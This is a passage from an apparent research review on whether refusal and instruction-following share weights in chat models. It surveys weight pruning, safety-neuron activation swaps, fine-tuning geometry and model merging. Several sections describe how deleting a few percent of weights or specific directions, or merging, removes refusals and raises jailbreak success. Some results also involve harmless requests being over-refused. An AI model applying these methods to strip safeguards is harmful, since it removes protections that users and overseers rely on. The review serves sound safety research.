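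IFEval scores for the 138 versions that Cao and colleagues trained would directly test why refusals weaken. If harmless data weaken refusals by teaching obedience, the versions that comply with the most harmful requests should also follow IFEval's harmless instructions better and refuse fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. If the data only disturb the start of the answer, harmful compliance should rise without a consistent gain on IFEval. IFEval scores could also fall along with refusals, because Alpaca's short answers may teach a model to ignore constraints that it used to meet. Refusal and instruction-following would then both decline, with no trade-off between them.

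## Do refusals and instruction-following depend on the same weights?

Training on harmless data could weaken refusals by changing weights that a model also uses for other abilities, or weights that only refusals need. It is hard to tell which from activations, because separate weights can write to the same direction and shared weights can write to different ones. Researchers have therefore studied the weights directly. Experiments that deleted weights from trained chat models to see which behaviours got worse suggest that refusals depend on a small set of weights that other abilities can do without. Analyses of how training changes the weights, however, suggest that no part of them is reserved for safety.

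### Deleting the weights that refusals need

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. They gave each weight W two importance scores, one calculated from refusals of harmful requests and one from answers to harmless Alpaca instructions. A score estimates how much the loss L on those responses would change if the weight were zero:

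I = average of |W × ∂L/∂W|

For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. The researchers listed the weights with the highest refusal scores, took off the list any that also scored highly for harmless answers, and deleted the ones still on the list from the model.

Deleting less than 3% of the weights left the 7B model refusing almost none of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests was 58% before the deletion and stayed above 50% after it. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the tests have two options and three have four, so a fall from 58% to 50% would remove about two fifths of the model's lead over guessing.

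Another version of the experiment gives a cleaner result. Instead of single weights, Wei and colleagues removed directions from the output of each weight matrix. If Πₛ projects onto the main output directions for refusals and Πᵤ onto those for harmless answers, they subtracted

ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

which is the part of the refusal output at right angles to the harmless output. In one setting they removed the top 6 refusal directions, out of 4,096, and protected the top 96 harmless ones. The model then failed to refuse 71% of the harmful requests in ordinary use and more than 90% under two kinds of attack, while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

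Wei and colleagues' results are good evidence that some weights matter for refusals and hardly at all for multiple-choice questions. They provide little evidence about instruction-following, which the study did not test. The study also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so even gibberish would have counted.

The weights that matter most for refusals are not separable, however. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores without sparing any, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing just the top refusal direction from each matrix lowered it to 38%. Both figures are close to the accuracy expected from guessing. The separable weights are those left after the researchers excluded the shared ones.

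Freezing the refusal weights during further training did not reliably preserve refusals either. After training on 10 Alpaca examples, the model failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests, or 23% when Wei and colleagues froze the 67% of its weights that scored highest for refusal. After 100 examples, it failed to refuse 94% without freezing and 89% with it. The researchers suggest that training creates new routes around the original mechanism.

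### How later deletion experiments compare

Li and Kim (2024) repeated the deletion in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, using whole neurons and input channels instead of single weights. They sorted these units by whether they affect only safety, only utility, both or neither. The table shows the results of removing the safety-only units, which make up 1.3% of Llama 2 7B and 1.4% of Llama 3 8B.

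| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Successful attacks, with system prompt | Successful attacks, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.3% → 56.9% | 3% → 19% | 18% → 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2% → 57.6% | 2% → 80% | 29% → 93% |

So the separation also occurs in models other than Llama 2. Llama 2's system prompt again preserved most of its refusals, as it did when Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction.

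Removing utility-only units should damage other abilities but leave refusals in place. In Llama 2, removing them lowered accuracy to 42.7%, but it also raised the attack success rate without the system prompt from 18% to 48%. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.5 to 180, which means it could barely write, so this result can't show whether refusals survive the loss of instruction-following.

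Li and Kim also report that freezing 7.5% of the units during fine-tuning preserved safety. This conflicts with the results of Wei and colleagues, who froze far more of the weights and failed to preserve it. Freezing whole units may protect a complete pathway that freezing scattered weights protects only in part. Differences in training data and settings could also explain the conflict.

Small deletions don't always have such large effects. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) used a second model, trained to describe changes to Qwen3-14B's weights, to choose which rows of the weight matrices to delete. At a deletion rate of 0.5%, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell only from 57.9% to 55.4% when the rows were chosen to weaken refusals, and rose to 64.1% when they were chosen to maintain safety. This method may have missed the weights that refusals need most. Training also affects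 how heavily refusals rely on a few weights. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes safety training that switches off the most safety-related neurons while the model learns to refuse, which forces it to use other weights.

### A deletion that did affect instruction-following

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment by deleting weights that help a model carry out harmful requests. They also measured instruction-following with IFEval and Alpaca prompts. Their importance score keeps its sign, so it distinguishes weights that promote harmful answers from those that suppress them. As before, they spared any weight important for harmless Alpaca answers.

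The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Deleting the top-ranked 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama, sharply reduced harmful answers. The reduction held when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer or had also removed the model's refusals. Deleting the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have this effect.

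Deleting the weights changed most benchmark scores only slightly, with the largest drop in instruction-following. It also made the models refuse some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance, so some of the deleted weights must normally suppress refusals.

Among the deletion results, this one is the most relevant to whether refusal and instruction-following share weights, because it measures instruction-following directly and shows a drop despite a filter meant to prevent one. But over-refusal also lowers IFEval scores and may explain the whole drop.

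Orgad and colleagues could not delete factual knowledge in the same way without wider damage. Harmful compliance was harder to separate from other abilities in base models than in chat models. Across successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, it became easier to separate during post-training, especially after preference training. A chat version of Mistral 7B without explicit safety training showed no separation once the researchers had ablated its refusals. So the separation seems to come from safety training, although the versions of a model also differ in how much other training they have had.

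Deleting weights for another skill can even strengthen refusals. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that removing neurons specific to reasoning made two small reasoning models give fewer harmful answers, while removing random neurons made no difference. Reasoning training may have suppressed an intact refusal mechanism, or the models may have become less able to produce harmful answers because they reasoned less well.

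### Projecting updates onto the alignment directions

Deleting weights can show that a model needs them, but not that training on a new task will leave them unchanged. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined the changes that training makes in five models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version.

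They began with the alignment update, which is the chat model's weights minus the base model's:

Δ_A = W_chat − W_base

For each weight matrix, a singular value decomposition ranks the directions in this update by how much of the change lies along them. If the columns of Uₖ are the top k directions, the matrix

Pₖ = Uₖ Uₖᵀ

projects onto them. Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat model, which produced a further update Δ_T, and either kept only the part along the alignment directions or removed that part:

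W_keep = W_chat + Pₖ Δ_T

W_remove = W_chat + (I − Pₖ) Δ_T

In the paper, an update's energy is its squared length. If an update is (3, 4) and the only alignment direction is (1, 0), the kept part is (3, 0), which has 9/25, or 36%, of the energy.

They compared the leading directions with two controls: k directions picked at random from the same decomposition, and the top k directions of a random matrix. They repeated the tests on base models they had fine-tuned only on safe responses, in case ordinary alignment training mixes safety with too many other behaviors.

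One fine-tuning set contained 20,000 maths problems and the other contained 4,000 harmful answers. If the leading directions encoded safety, training on the harmful answers should change the weights along them more than training on maths does, but it didn't. With both sets, the leading directions held no more of the update's energy than random directions did.

Yet changes along the leading directions had more effect. Keeping only the part of the maths update along these directions preserved more of the gain in maths than keeping an equally large random part, and the same was true of the harmful update and the rise in harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training influences behaviour most along these directions, whatever it teaches.

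They then mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% harmful examples, to test whether they could remove the harm and keep the maths. Removing the leading directions lowered maths accuracy faster than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. A defence that filters out the leading directions would therefore do worse than one that filters at random.

The table gives results for keeping half of the directions after training on the mixture. Each cell shows GSM8K accuracy, then the average harm score on AdvBench, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

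| Model | Before training | Leading half kept | Random half kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 55%, 1.80 | 53%, 1.63 | 60%, 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.62 | 73%, 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.60 | 76%, 1.46 | 81%, 1.96 |

These figures don't fully match the conclusion. In the 7B model, the leading half added no more maths accuracy than the random half but almost twice as much harm (0.30 points compared with 0.16). The differences are small and may be noise, but the leading directions could be slightly more important for harmful behaviour than for maths.

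These experiments also measure usefulness only by maths accuracy. They show that learning maths and learning to give harmful answers change behaviour through shared directions in the weights, but it is an assumption that learning to keep to a word limit uses those directions too.

### Measuring the overlap between updates

The alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also compared the updates directly. For each pair of updates, they took the smallest sets of leading directions, Q₁ and Q₂, that hold a chosen share of each update's energy, and calculated

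overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the space that the larger one spans, and 0 if the two are at right angles. If each update has two directions, and they share one of them while the other two are perpendicular, the overlap is 1/2. For random directions in a space of d dimensions, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d, which would be 0.02 for two directions in 100 dimensions.

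All pairs overlapped more than random directions would. In the comparison with the ordinary chat models, harmful training overlapped most with maths training. In the models trained only on safe responses, the safety update overlapped more with maths training than with harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues had expected harmful training and alignment to overlap most, since both change safety, though in opposite ways.

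This is evidence against there being a region of the weights that only safety-related training changes. But the maths and harmful-training updates may overlap partly because both came from the same kind of short fine-tuning, starting from the same chat model, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer post-training.

Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations and found that harmful prompts shared about as many leading directions with maths prompts as with other harmful prompts. They take this as evidence that models don't represent safety separately in activations either. Probes can still reliably distinguish harmful from harmless requests, because the measure compares only the directions that activations span, not where they lie along those directions. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1) span the same two directions as (−3, 1) and (−3,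 −1), so the two groups have an overlap of 1, but the sign of the first number separates them. The measure could also easily miss a single refusal direction among many shared ones, particularly if activations vary little along it, as Reblitz-Richardson found in Olmo 3.

### The same neurons with different activations

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that safety and helpfulness share components. The researchers define a neuron as one of the intermediate values inside an MLP block. They trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, first on ordinary conversations and then with DPO for safety. The training could only multiply each neuron's activation by a learned constant. Each neuron therefore kept the same incoming and outgoing weights, so it can be compared across versions of a model.

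To find safety neurons, researchers measured how much each neuron's activation differed before and after safety training. They then tested the 20,000 neurons that differed most, which were 3% to 6% of all neurons. At each token, they ran the safety-trained model, copied its activations for these neurons into the less safe model, and let that model choose the next word. On a harm score where lower is safer, this took Llama 2 from −2.4 to −12.0, about as low as the safety-trained model's −11.8. Copying random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

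Chen and colleagues then repeated the search in models trained with DPO on other goals. The neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated, while the rankings for reasoning and for extracting information from text were much less similar to either. So the overlap between safety and helpfulness isn't just a set of neurons that any training would change.

About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. The researchers copied only these neurons' activations between the safety-trained and helpfulness-trained models, in both directions. The table shows how each model's scores changed.

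| Model | Safety model with helpful activations: helpfulness | Safety model with helpful activations: harm | Helpful model with safe activations: helpfulness | Helpful model with safe activations: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +9.3 | +9.7 | −3.5 | −12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.3 | +7.4 | −1.1 | −11.9 |
| Gemma 7B | +2.1 | +2.8 | −2.9 | −8.3 |

The swap replaced one useful pattern of activation with another, so the neurons kept working. It changed both behaviours, making the model either more helpful and more harmful or less of both. Deleting a neuron would be weaker evidence, because it can damage two behaviours just by breaking something that both need. Comparing the directions of two updates can't show that both behaviours change, because an overlap in weights may have no effect on behaviour.

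But the trade-off comes partly from how it was measured. Chen and colleagues scored both helpfulness and harm on BeaverTails, a dataset for testing how models handle harmful requests. A model that stops refusing such requests will usually score higher on both. The experiment shows that the shared neurons control whether a model refuses or complies, but not that a model with safe activations would follow harmless instructions less well.

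The training method may also exaggerate the conflict. Each neuron's multiplier is the same for every prompt, so it can't be raised for harmless requests and lowered for harmful ones. The neuron can respond differently to the two only through differences already present in its input. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model could learn to use the same neurons differently for different requests. Two behaviours can therefore share neurons without one getting worse whenever the other improves.

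### Attention heads that affect both refusal and truthfulness

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap in the attention heads of Llama 3 8B. They trained a LoRA adapter, small enough to amount to a single steering direction, on false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Steering in the opposite direction made the model more truthful but less likely to refuse.

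| Strength of steering towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Successful attacks, AdvBench | Successful attacks, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

To find the cause, they switched off one head at a time and compared how much the log-probabilities of a false answer and a true one fell:

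C = (fall for the false answer) − (fall for the true answer)

A head with a positive C supports false answers. The researchers identified the heads that support refusal by using refusals and harmful answers in place of true and false ones. Some heads appeared in both lists. When the researchers suppressed the top 20 of these and strengthened heads that work against refusal, attacks succeeded much more often.

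That confirms that the shared heads matter for refusal, as their selection would suggest, but a single head can carry several signals. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find refusal features within the shared heads, then blocked changes along those features while fine-tuning the model on common-sense questions. AdvBench attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 2.9% after ordinary LoRA training, and average accuracy was 75.1% compared with 76.4%. This suggests that refusal and truthfulness can be largely separated even within a head they share.

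Refusal and truthfulness are also not controlled by a single shared signal. In this experiment, making the model more truthful weakened its refusals. But when Arditi and colleagues removed refusals by ablating the refusal direction, the models became less truthful. If one signal controlled both behaviours, they would change in the same direction in both experiments or in opposite directions in both. Neither experiment involved following constraints.

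### Could an update start out safe and then turn?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue in four steps that fine-tuning can affect refusals even if they depend on only a few directions among billions, because the path of training curves. This contradicts the intuition that a random update should almost never touch so few directions. The same intuition underlies methods that merge models by treating their task vectors as orthogonal.

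1. Assume that the original model is already optimal at refusing, so that any small change Δθ in its weights makes it worse by about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. The matrix F, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction affects the model's refusals.
2. Assume that F is large along only a few sensitive directions. Changes along the others do almost no harm.
3. Assume that the first training steps on a new task are nearly at right angles to the sensitive directions.
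4. Assume that the gradient turns towards those directions as training proceeds. The movement along them then grows with the square of training time t, and since the harm grows with the square of the movement, it grows at least as fast as t⁴.

A small invented example shows how training on a new task can come to change a weight that refusals need, even if it doesn't at first. Let x be a weight that the new task needs and y a weight that refusals need, and let the task's loss be −x + 0.2xy. Both weights start at 0, where the gradient involves only x, so training initially changes only x. As x grows, the 0.2xy term makes y decrease. After time t, x is about t and y is about −0.1t². If the harm to refusals is 5y², it is about 0.05 at t = 1 and 0.8 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by about 16.

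The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it depends mainly on the fourth, and the proof does not show that real training tasks satisfy it. Without the term 0.2xy in the example, training would never weaken refusals. The first assumption is also strong, since no chat model refuses perfectly, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions would be enough.

Their experiments test parts of the argument on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sensitivity to changes was concentrated in a few directions, as the second assumption requires. Some methods for repairing refusals also rely on low-rank safety gradients. But the researchers measured sensitivity only on safe responses, so the same directions could be just as important for any fluent answer rather than specific to refusals.

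They also calculated how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, updates with more overlap usually did more harm, but one set of Alpaca examples raised Llama's harm score from 1.11 to 3.70 even though its overlap was not unusually high. With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly predict harm. These comparisons do not test the fourth-power law, which describes how harm grows during training.

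The law predicts that damage to refusals starts slowly and then grows rapidly. This fits Qi and colleagues' results poorly, since most of the damage came in the first 10 steps when they trained Llama 2 on conversation summaries. It better fits the decline in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, which was slow at first and then steep. In practice, fine-tuning does not always cause this damage. In Springer and colleagues' own tests, LoRA training on maths problems or conversation summaries left Llama's harm score at 1.10.

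### Can both sets of findings be right?

The findings seem to conflict, but deletion and training ask different things of the weights. Deletion shows whether a model can do without a weight, while an update shows which weights training changes. A model with only three weights can produce both sets of results. Suppose that

strength of refusal = a × b

performance on other tasks = a × c

with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, so that refusal starts at 6 and the other tasks at 8. Deleting b removes refusal and leaves the other tasks at 8, as when Wei and colleagues deleted weights that only refusals need. Deleting a removes both, as when they deleted the top refusal weights without sparing any.

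Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. The gradient of a × c is 4 for a and 2 for c, so training on the other tasks changes a twice as much as c. The gradient of a × b is 3 for a and 2 for b, so harmful training, which lowers refusal, also changes a more than b. Both updates therefore share a change to a, and removing it weakens both, much as Ponkshe and colleagues found. Freezing b doesn't protect refusal, because a can still change.

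The findings are therefore compatible. A small set of weights can be necessary for refusal even though most training affects refusal through weights that other abilities share. Weights can also be necessary for refusal without being sufficient for it. Orgad and colleagues point out that deleting every weight except the ones they identified makes the model collapse.

In these experiments, though, c is mostly maths or multiple-choice accuracy. To find weights specific to instruction-following, researchers could calculate importance scores from pairs of answers to the same harmless request, one that keeps to a word limit and one that ignores it. Both answers would need much the same knowledge and fluency, so weights that make the first more likely would be good candidates. If deleting them lowered IFEval scores but left refusals and general knowledge intact, the result would complement the deletions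 that remove mainly refusals. If refusals weakened too, and deleting random weights of similar size did not weaken them, refusal and instruction-following would be entangled in the weights.

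## What happens to both when models are merged?

Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model without further training. It is a fairly direct way to test whether refusal and instruction-following are entangled in the weights. If one copy of a model learns to refuse and another learns to follow constraints, researchers can combine the two sets of weight changes and check whether the merged model does both. Few have done this, and most merging studies measure only one of the two behaviours.

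### How merging works

Most methods start from task vectors. If θ₀ is the original model and θ₁ a fine-tuned version, the task vector is τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors together, scales the sum and adds it to the original model:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

Linear averaging takes the mean of the fine-tuned models' weights. For two models, this is the same as task arithmetic with λ = 1/2.

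With either method, opposite changes to the same weight cancel out. TIES tries to limit this in three steps, as He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *MergeBench*:

1. Trim each task vector by setting its smallest entries to zero.
2. For each weight, choose the sign, positive or negative, with the larger total change.
3. Combine only the changes that have the chosen sign.

Suppose two trimmed task vectors are (4, 0, −1) and (−2, 3, 0). For the first weight, 4 is larger in magnitude than −2, so TIES discards the −2 and gets (4, 3, −1). Linear averaging gives (1, 1.5, −0.5). Another method, DARE, deletes entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

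Averaging two networks might be expected to produce nonsense, and it often does if they were trained separately, because they may store the same feature in different neurons. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), the explanation for why merging works is that models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay in one region of low loss. If both models are close to a minimum of the loss, averaging them raises it by at most

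(L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

above the mean of their two losses, where L limits how sharply the loss curves. But this assumes that both models minimise the same loss. It doesn't guarantee that a model trained to refuse and a model trained to follow constraints will merge well.

### The chat vector

An early experiment transferred both behaviours at once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, trained the base version of Llama 2 13B further on Traditional Chinese text. They then added the "chat vector", which is the difference between Llama 2's chat and base weights:

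θ_new = θ_Chinese + (θ_chat − θ_base)

For comparison, they fine-tuned the Chinese model on GPT-4's responses to about 80,000 prompts. They also tested Chinese-LLaMA, a Chinese model from another group.

They measured instruction-following and safety separately. For instruction-following, GPT-4 rated answers to 80 general questions on a scale from 0 to 10, which measures overall quality more than obedience to constraints. For safety, GPT-3.5 judged answers to 200 prompts on each of seven topics. The table shows the quality ratings without a system prompt and the average unsafe rate over the seven topics.

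| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese Llama 2, chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1% |
| Traditional Chinese Llama 2, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 21.4% |
| Traditional Chinese Llama 2, both | 7.37 | 3.4% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, chat vector | 7.07 | 0.7% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, half the chat vector | 4.61 | 16.2% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuning | 7.58 | 1.7% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuning and half the chat vector | 7.89 | 0.4% |

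The chat vector contains everything that post-training changed, so the joint transfer doesn't show that the behaviours are entangled. Suppose that refusal depends on one weight and instruction-following on another, and that post-training raised the first by 2 and the second by 3. The chat vector is then (2, 3). Adding it transfers both behaviours and halving it weakens both, even though they depend on different weights.

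Halving the vector also raised the share of safety prompts that Chinese-LLaMA answered in Chinese from 20.9% to 99.9%. Llama 2's safety training was probably mostly in English, so some of the lost safety may come from the switch to Chinese.

The fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model answered general questions reasonably well, but 66% of its answers to prompts about insults were unsafe, compared with 13.5% for the model with the chat vector. A model can therefore learn to follow instructions without becoming safe. This evidence is behavioural, and the result depends on the training data, since the fine-tuned Chinese-LLaMA was much safer.

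### Separate specialists

A better test needs one task vector for each behaviour, and He et al. trained models from which these can be computed. They started from eight Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, four base and four instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model for instruction-following, safety, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. They trained the instruction-following copies on about 30,000 constraint prompts from Tülu 3 and the safety copies on about 348,000 safety examples. Their tests included IFEval and refusals of harmful requests.

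He et al. merged all five specialist models and divided the merged model's score in each area by the score of that area's specialist. The average of these ratios was usually about 90% or more when the specialists started from instruction-tuned models, and between 57% and 81% when they started from the smaller base models.

These averages are weak evidence about refusal and instruction-following, however. A merged model could average 90% by matching four specialists and scoring half as well as the fifth on IFEval. The instruction-tuned models could also refuse and follow instructions before this training, so a high score doesn't show that the merge preserved what the specialists learned. The specialists are public, so researchers could merge only the safety and instruction-following ones and report the two results separately.

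Other studies measure instruction-following after merging but pair it with skills other than refusal. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) selects merges of clinical and instruction-tuned models based on their scores on medical tests and IFEval. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) reports that every merging method it tested lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's IFEval scores.

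*RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes the task vectors for reasoning and instruction-following as nearly orthogonal, which suggests that the two skills interfere little. Even with this low overlap, a merged model can lose its output format by omitting the marker that separates its reasoning from its answer.

### One unsafe model among safe ones

In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can also make the result unsafe.

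Later work shows the damage isn't inevitable. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) describes adding an alignment vector to models specialised in a subject. The merged models balanced knowledge and safety better than either model that went into them. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning limits the loss of safety while still improving task performance. SafeMERGE, a repair method, also uses merging.

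Merging a chat model with its own base model weakens safety too. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell nearly to the base model's level as its share of the merge increased. Scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. The paper presents this as evidence that merging doesn't release dangerous capabilities. But Epifantsev and colleagues found that chat models almost never refuse WMDP questions in multiple-choice form, so the scores can't show whether merging affects refusals.

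### A model that refuses and a model that grades

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two copies of Gemma 3 1B, each fully fine-tuned on a different safety-related task. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, using the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a dataset that also contains harmless prompts.

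They merged the two models with equal weight in four ways: linear averaging, TIES, DARE-TIES (which adds DARE's random deletion to TIES), and SLERP, which follows an arc between the models' weights instead of a straight line.

| Model | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
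| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merged models kept most of their refusals and lost nearly all their ability to grade. SLERP gave almost the same result as linear averaging because the models' weights were so similar that the arc SLERP follows between them was practically a straight line.

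The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not point in opposite directions. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer, and Choudhary and colleagues argue that this difference in size caused the collapse.

The vectors' sizes can matter even when the vectors don't overlap. For example, if the refusal vector is (4, 0) and the grading vector is (0, 1), their average is (2, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the refusal vector and only 0.24 with the grading vector.

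Each behaviour still keeps half of its own change, so grading disappears only if half is too little to produce it or if the two behaviours compete. If starting the answer with a refusal scores 2 and starting it with a grade scores 0.5, the model refuses 82% of the time. If the original vectors had been equally long, it would refuse half the time.

TIES can favour the longer vector even more. Suppose the refusal vector is (4, 4) and the grading vector is (1, −1). These are also orthogonal, and the first is four times as long. Their signs conflict at the second weight, where TIES keeps the 4 and discards the −1. If it then averages the remaining changes, the result is (2.5, 4), which keeps 81% of the refusal change but points slightly away from the grading vector. In the real models, TIES kept the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of such conflicts.

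### Matching the amount of training data

The refusal specialist had trained on 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on about 9,000, so Choudhary and colleagues trained another refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Training on fewer examples made large weight changes about 40 times rarer.

| Model after matching | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
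|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal specialist | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Linear | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

Only the DARE-TIES merge improved at grading. It also lost most of its refusals, and its scores on jailbreaks and harmless prompts returned almost exactly to the original model's. This supports the idea that the amount of data matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the other three methods still failed to preserve grading.

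The new specialist also refused less often before the merge, at a rate of 77% instead of 88%, so the rerun changed both the size of the vector and the strength of the behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by scaling the original task vectors to the same length before merging.

### Did the merged models forget harm or the format?

Replying with a grade requires following instructions. Random guessing among four equally common grades would be right about 25% of the time, but every merged model scored lower, so most of their replies were probably not valid grades. Choudhary and colleagues describe the result as a loss of harm recognition, but the models may still have recognised harm and stopped reporting it in the required format. In other experiments, probes could still find information about harm in models whose behaviour had changed considerably.

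A refusal is hard to combine with either a grade or a one-letter answer. The grading specialist refused almost no jailbreaks, although its task did not require it to carry them out. Some of the conflict may therefore come from the chosen output format. The experiment did not test general instruction-following, such as keeping to a word limit.

Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that each specialist needed. Of the model's 104 heads, grading needed 76 and refusal needed 63, with 46 in common. If the two sets were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

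76 × 63 / 104 ≈ 46

so the overlap is no larger than chance would produce. The heads needed after merging included between 49% and 65% of those that grading had needed, but the merged models still could not grade. A component can remain important after its original function has gone.

### Leaving shared weights out of the merge

If the conflict comes from weights that matter for both tasks, leaving them out of the merge should help. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with safety and skills such as mathematics. The method scores weights by how much they affect each task, using a measure like the one Wei and colleagues used for their deletions. It selects the weights that score highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, excludes any that matter for more than one task, and merges only the changes to those that remain.

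The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. Mistral Instruct supplied the safety training, and MetaMath was the mathematics specialist.

| Model | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| MetaMath | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| TIES | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |
| LED-Merging, shared weights included | 63.0% | 72.9% |

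Excluding the shared weights greatly reduced successful attacks, but it also removed nearly all the improvement in mathematics, leaving the final model no better at GSM8K than Mistral Instruct. This suggests that safety and mathematics are entangled in the weights. It doesn't show that refusal and instruction-following are, because Ma and colleagues did not measure instruction-following with a test such as IFEval.

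The merged model's attack rate is also hard to explain because it is far below that of either source model. The merged model could be refusing more often or just giving less useful answers.

Ma and colleagues did notice when models completely lost the ability to follow instructions. Some merges with another method, Model Stock, produced models that repeated their prompt template instead of answering. One such model responded to a request for a toxic mercury compound with a copy of its system prompt and a statement that it didn't understand. Its attack rate would have been misleadingly low, so Ma and colleagues left out the safety scores for such models. Less severe damage could still lower a model's attack rate without being obvious enough for them to exclude it.

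### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Merging models doesn't always require a trade-off between safety and usefulness. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these goals. They compared merging the resulting models with training a single model on a mixture of all the data.

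Their harmlessness score averages results from Salad-Bench, which measures safety, and OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. Models score higher on OR-Bench when they refuse fewer harmless prompts. The table shows the two scores separately, along with MT-Bench, which rates the quality of answers in conversation from 1 to 10. The merges shown use Yang and colleagues' own method, which splits each task vector into ranked directions and makes the directions from different models orthogonal before adding them.

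| Model | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 8.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 8.58 |
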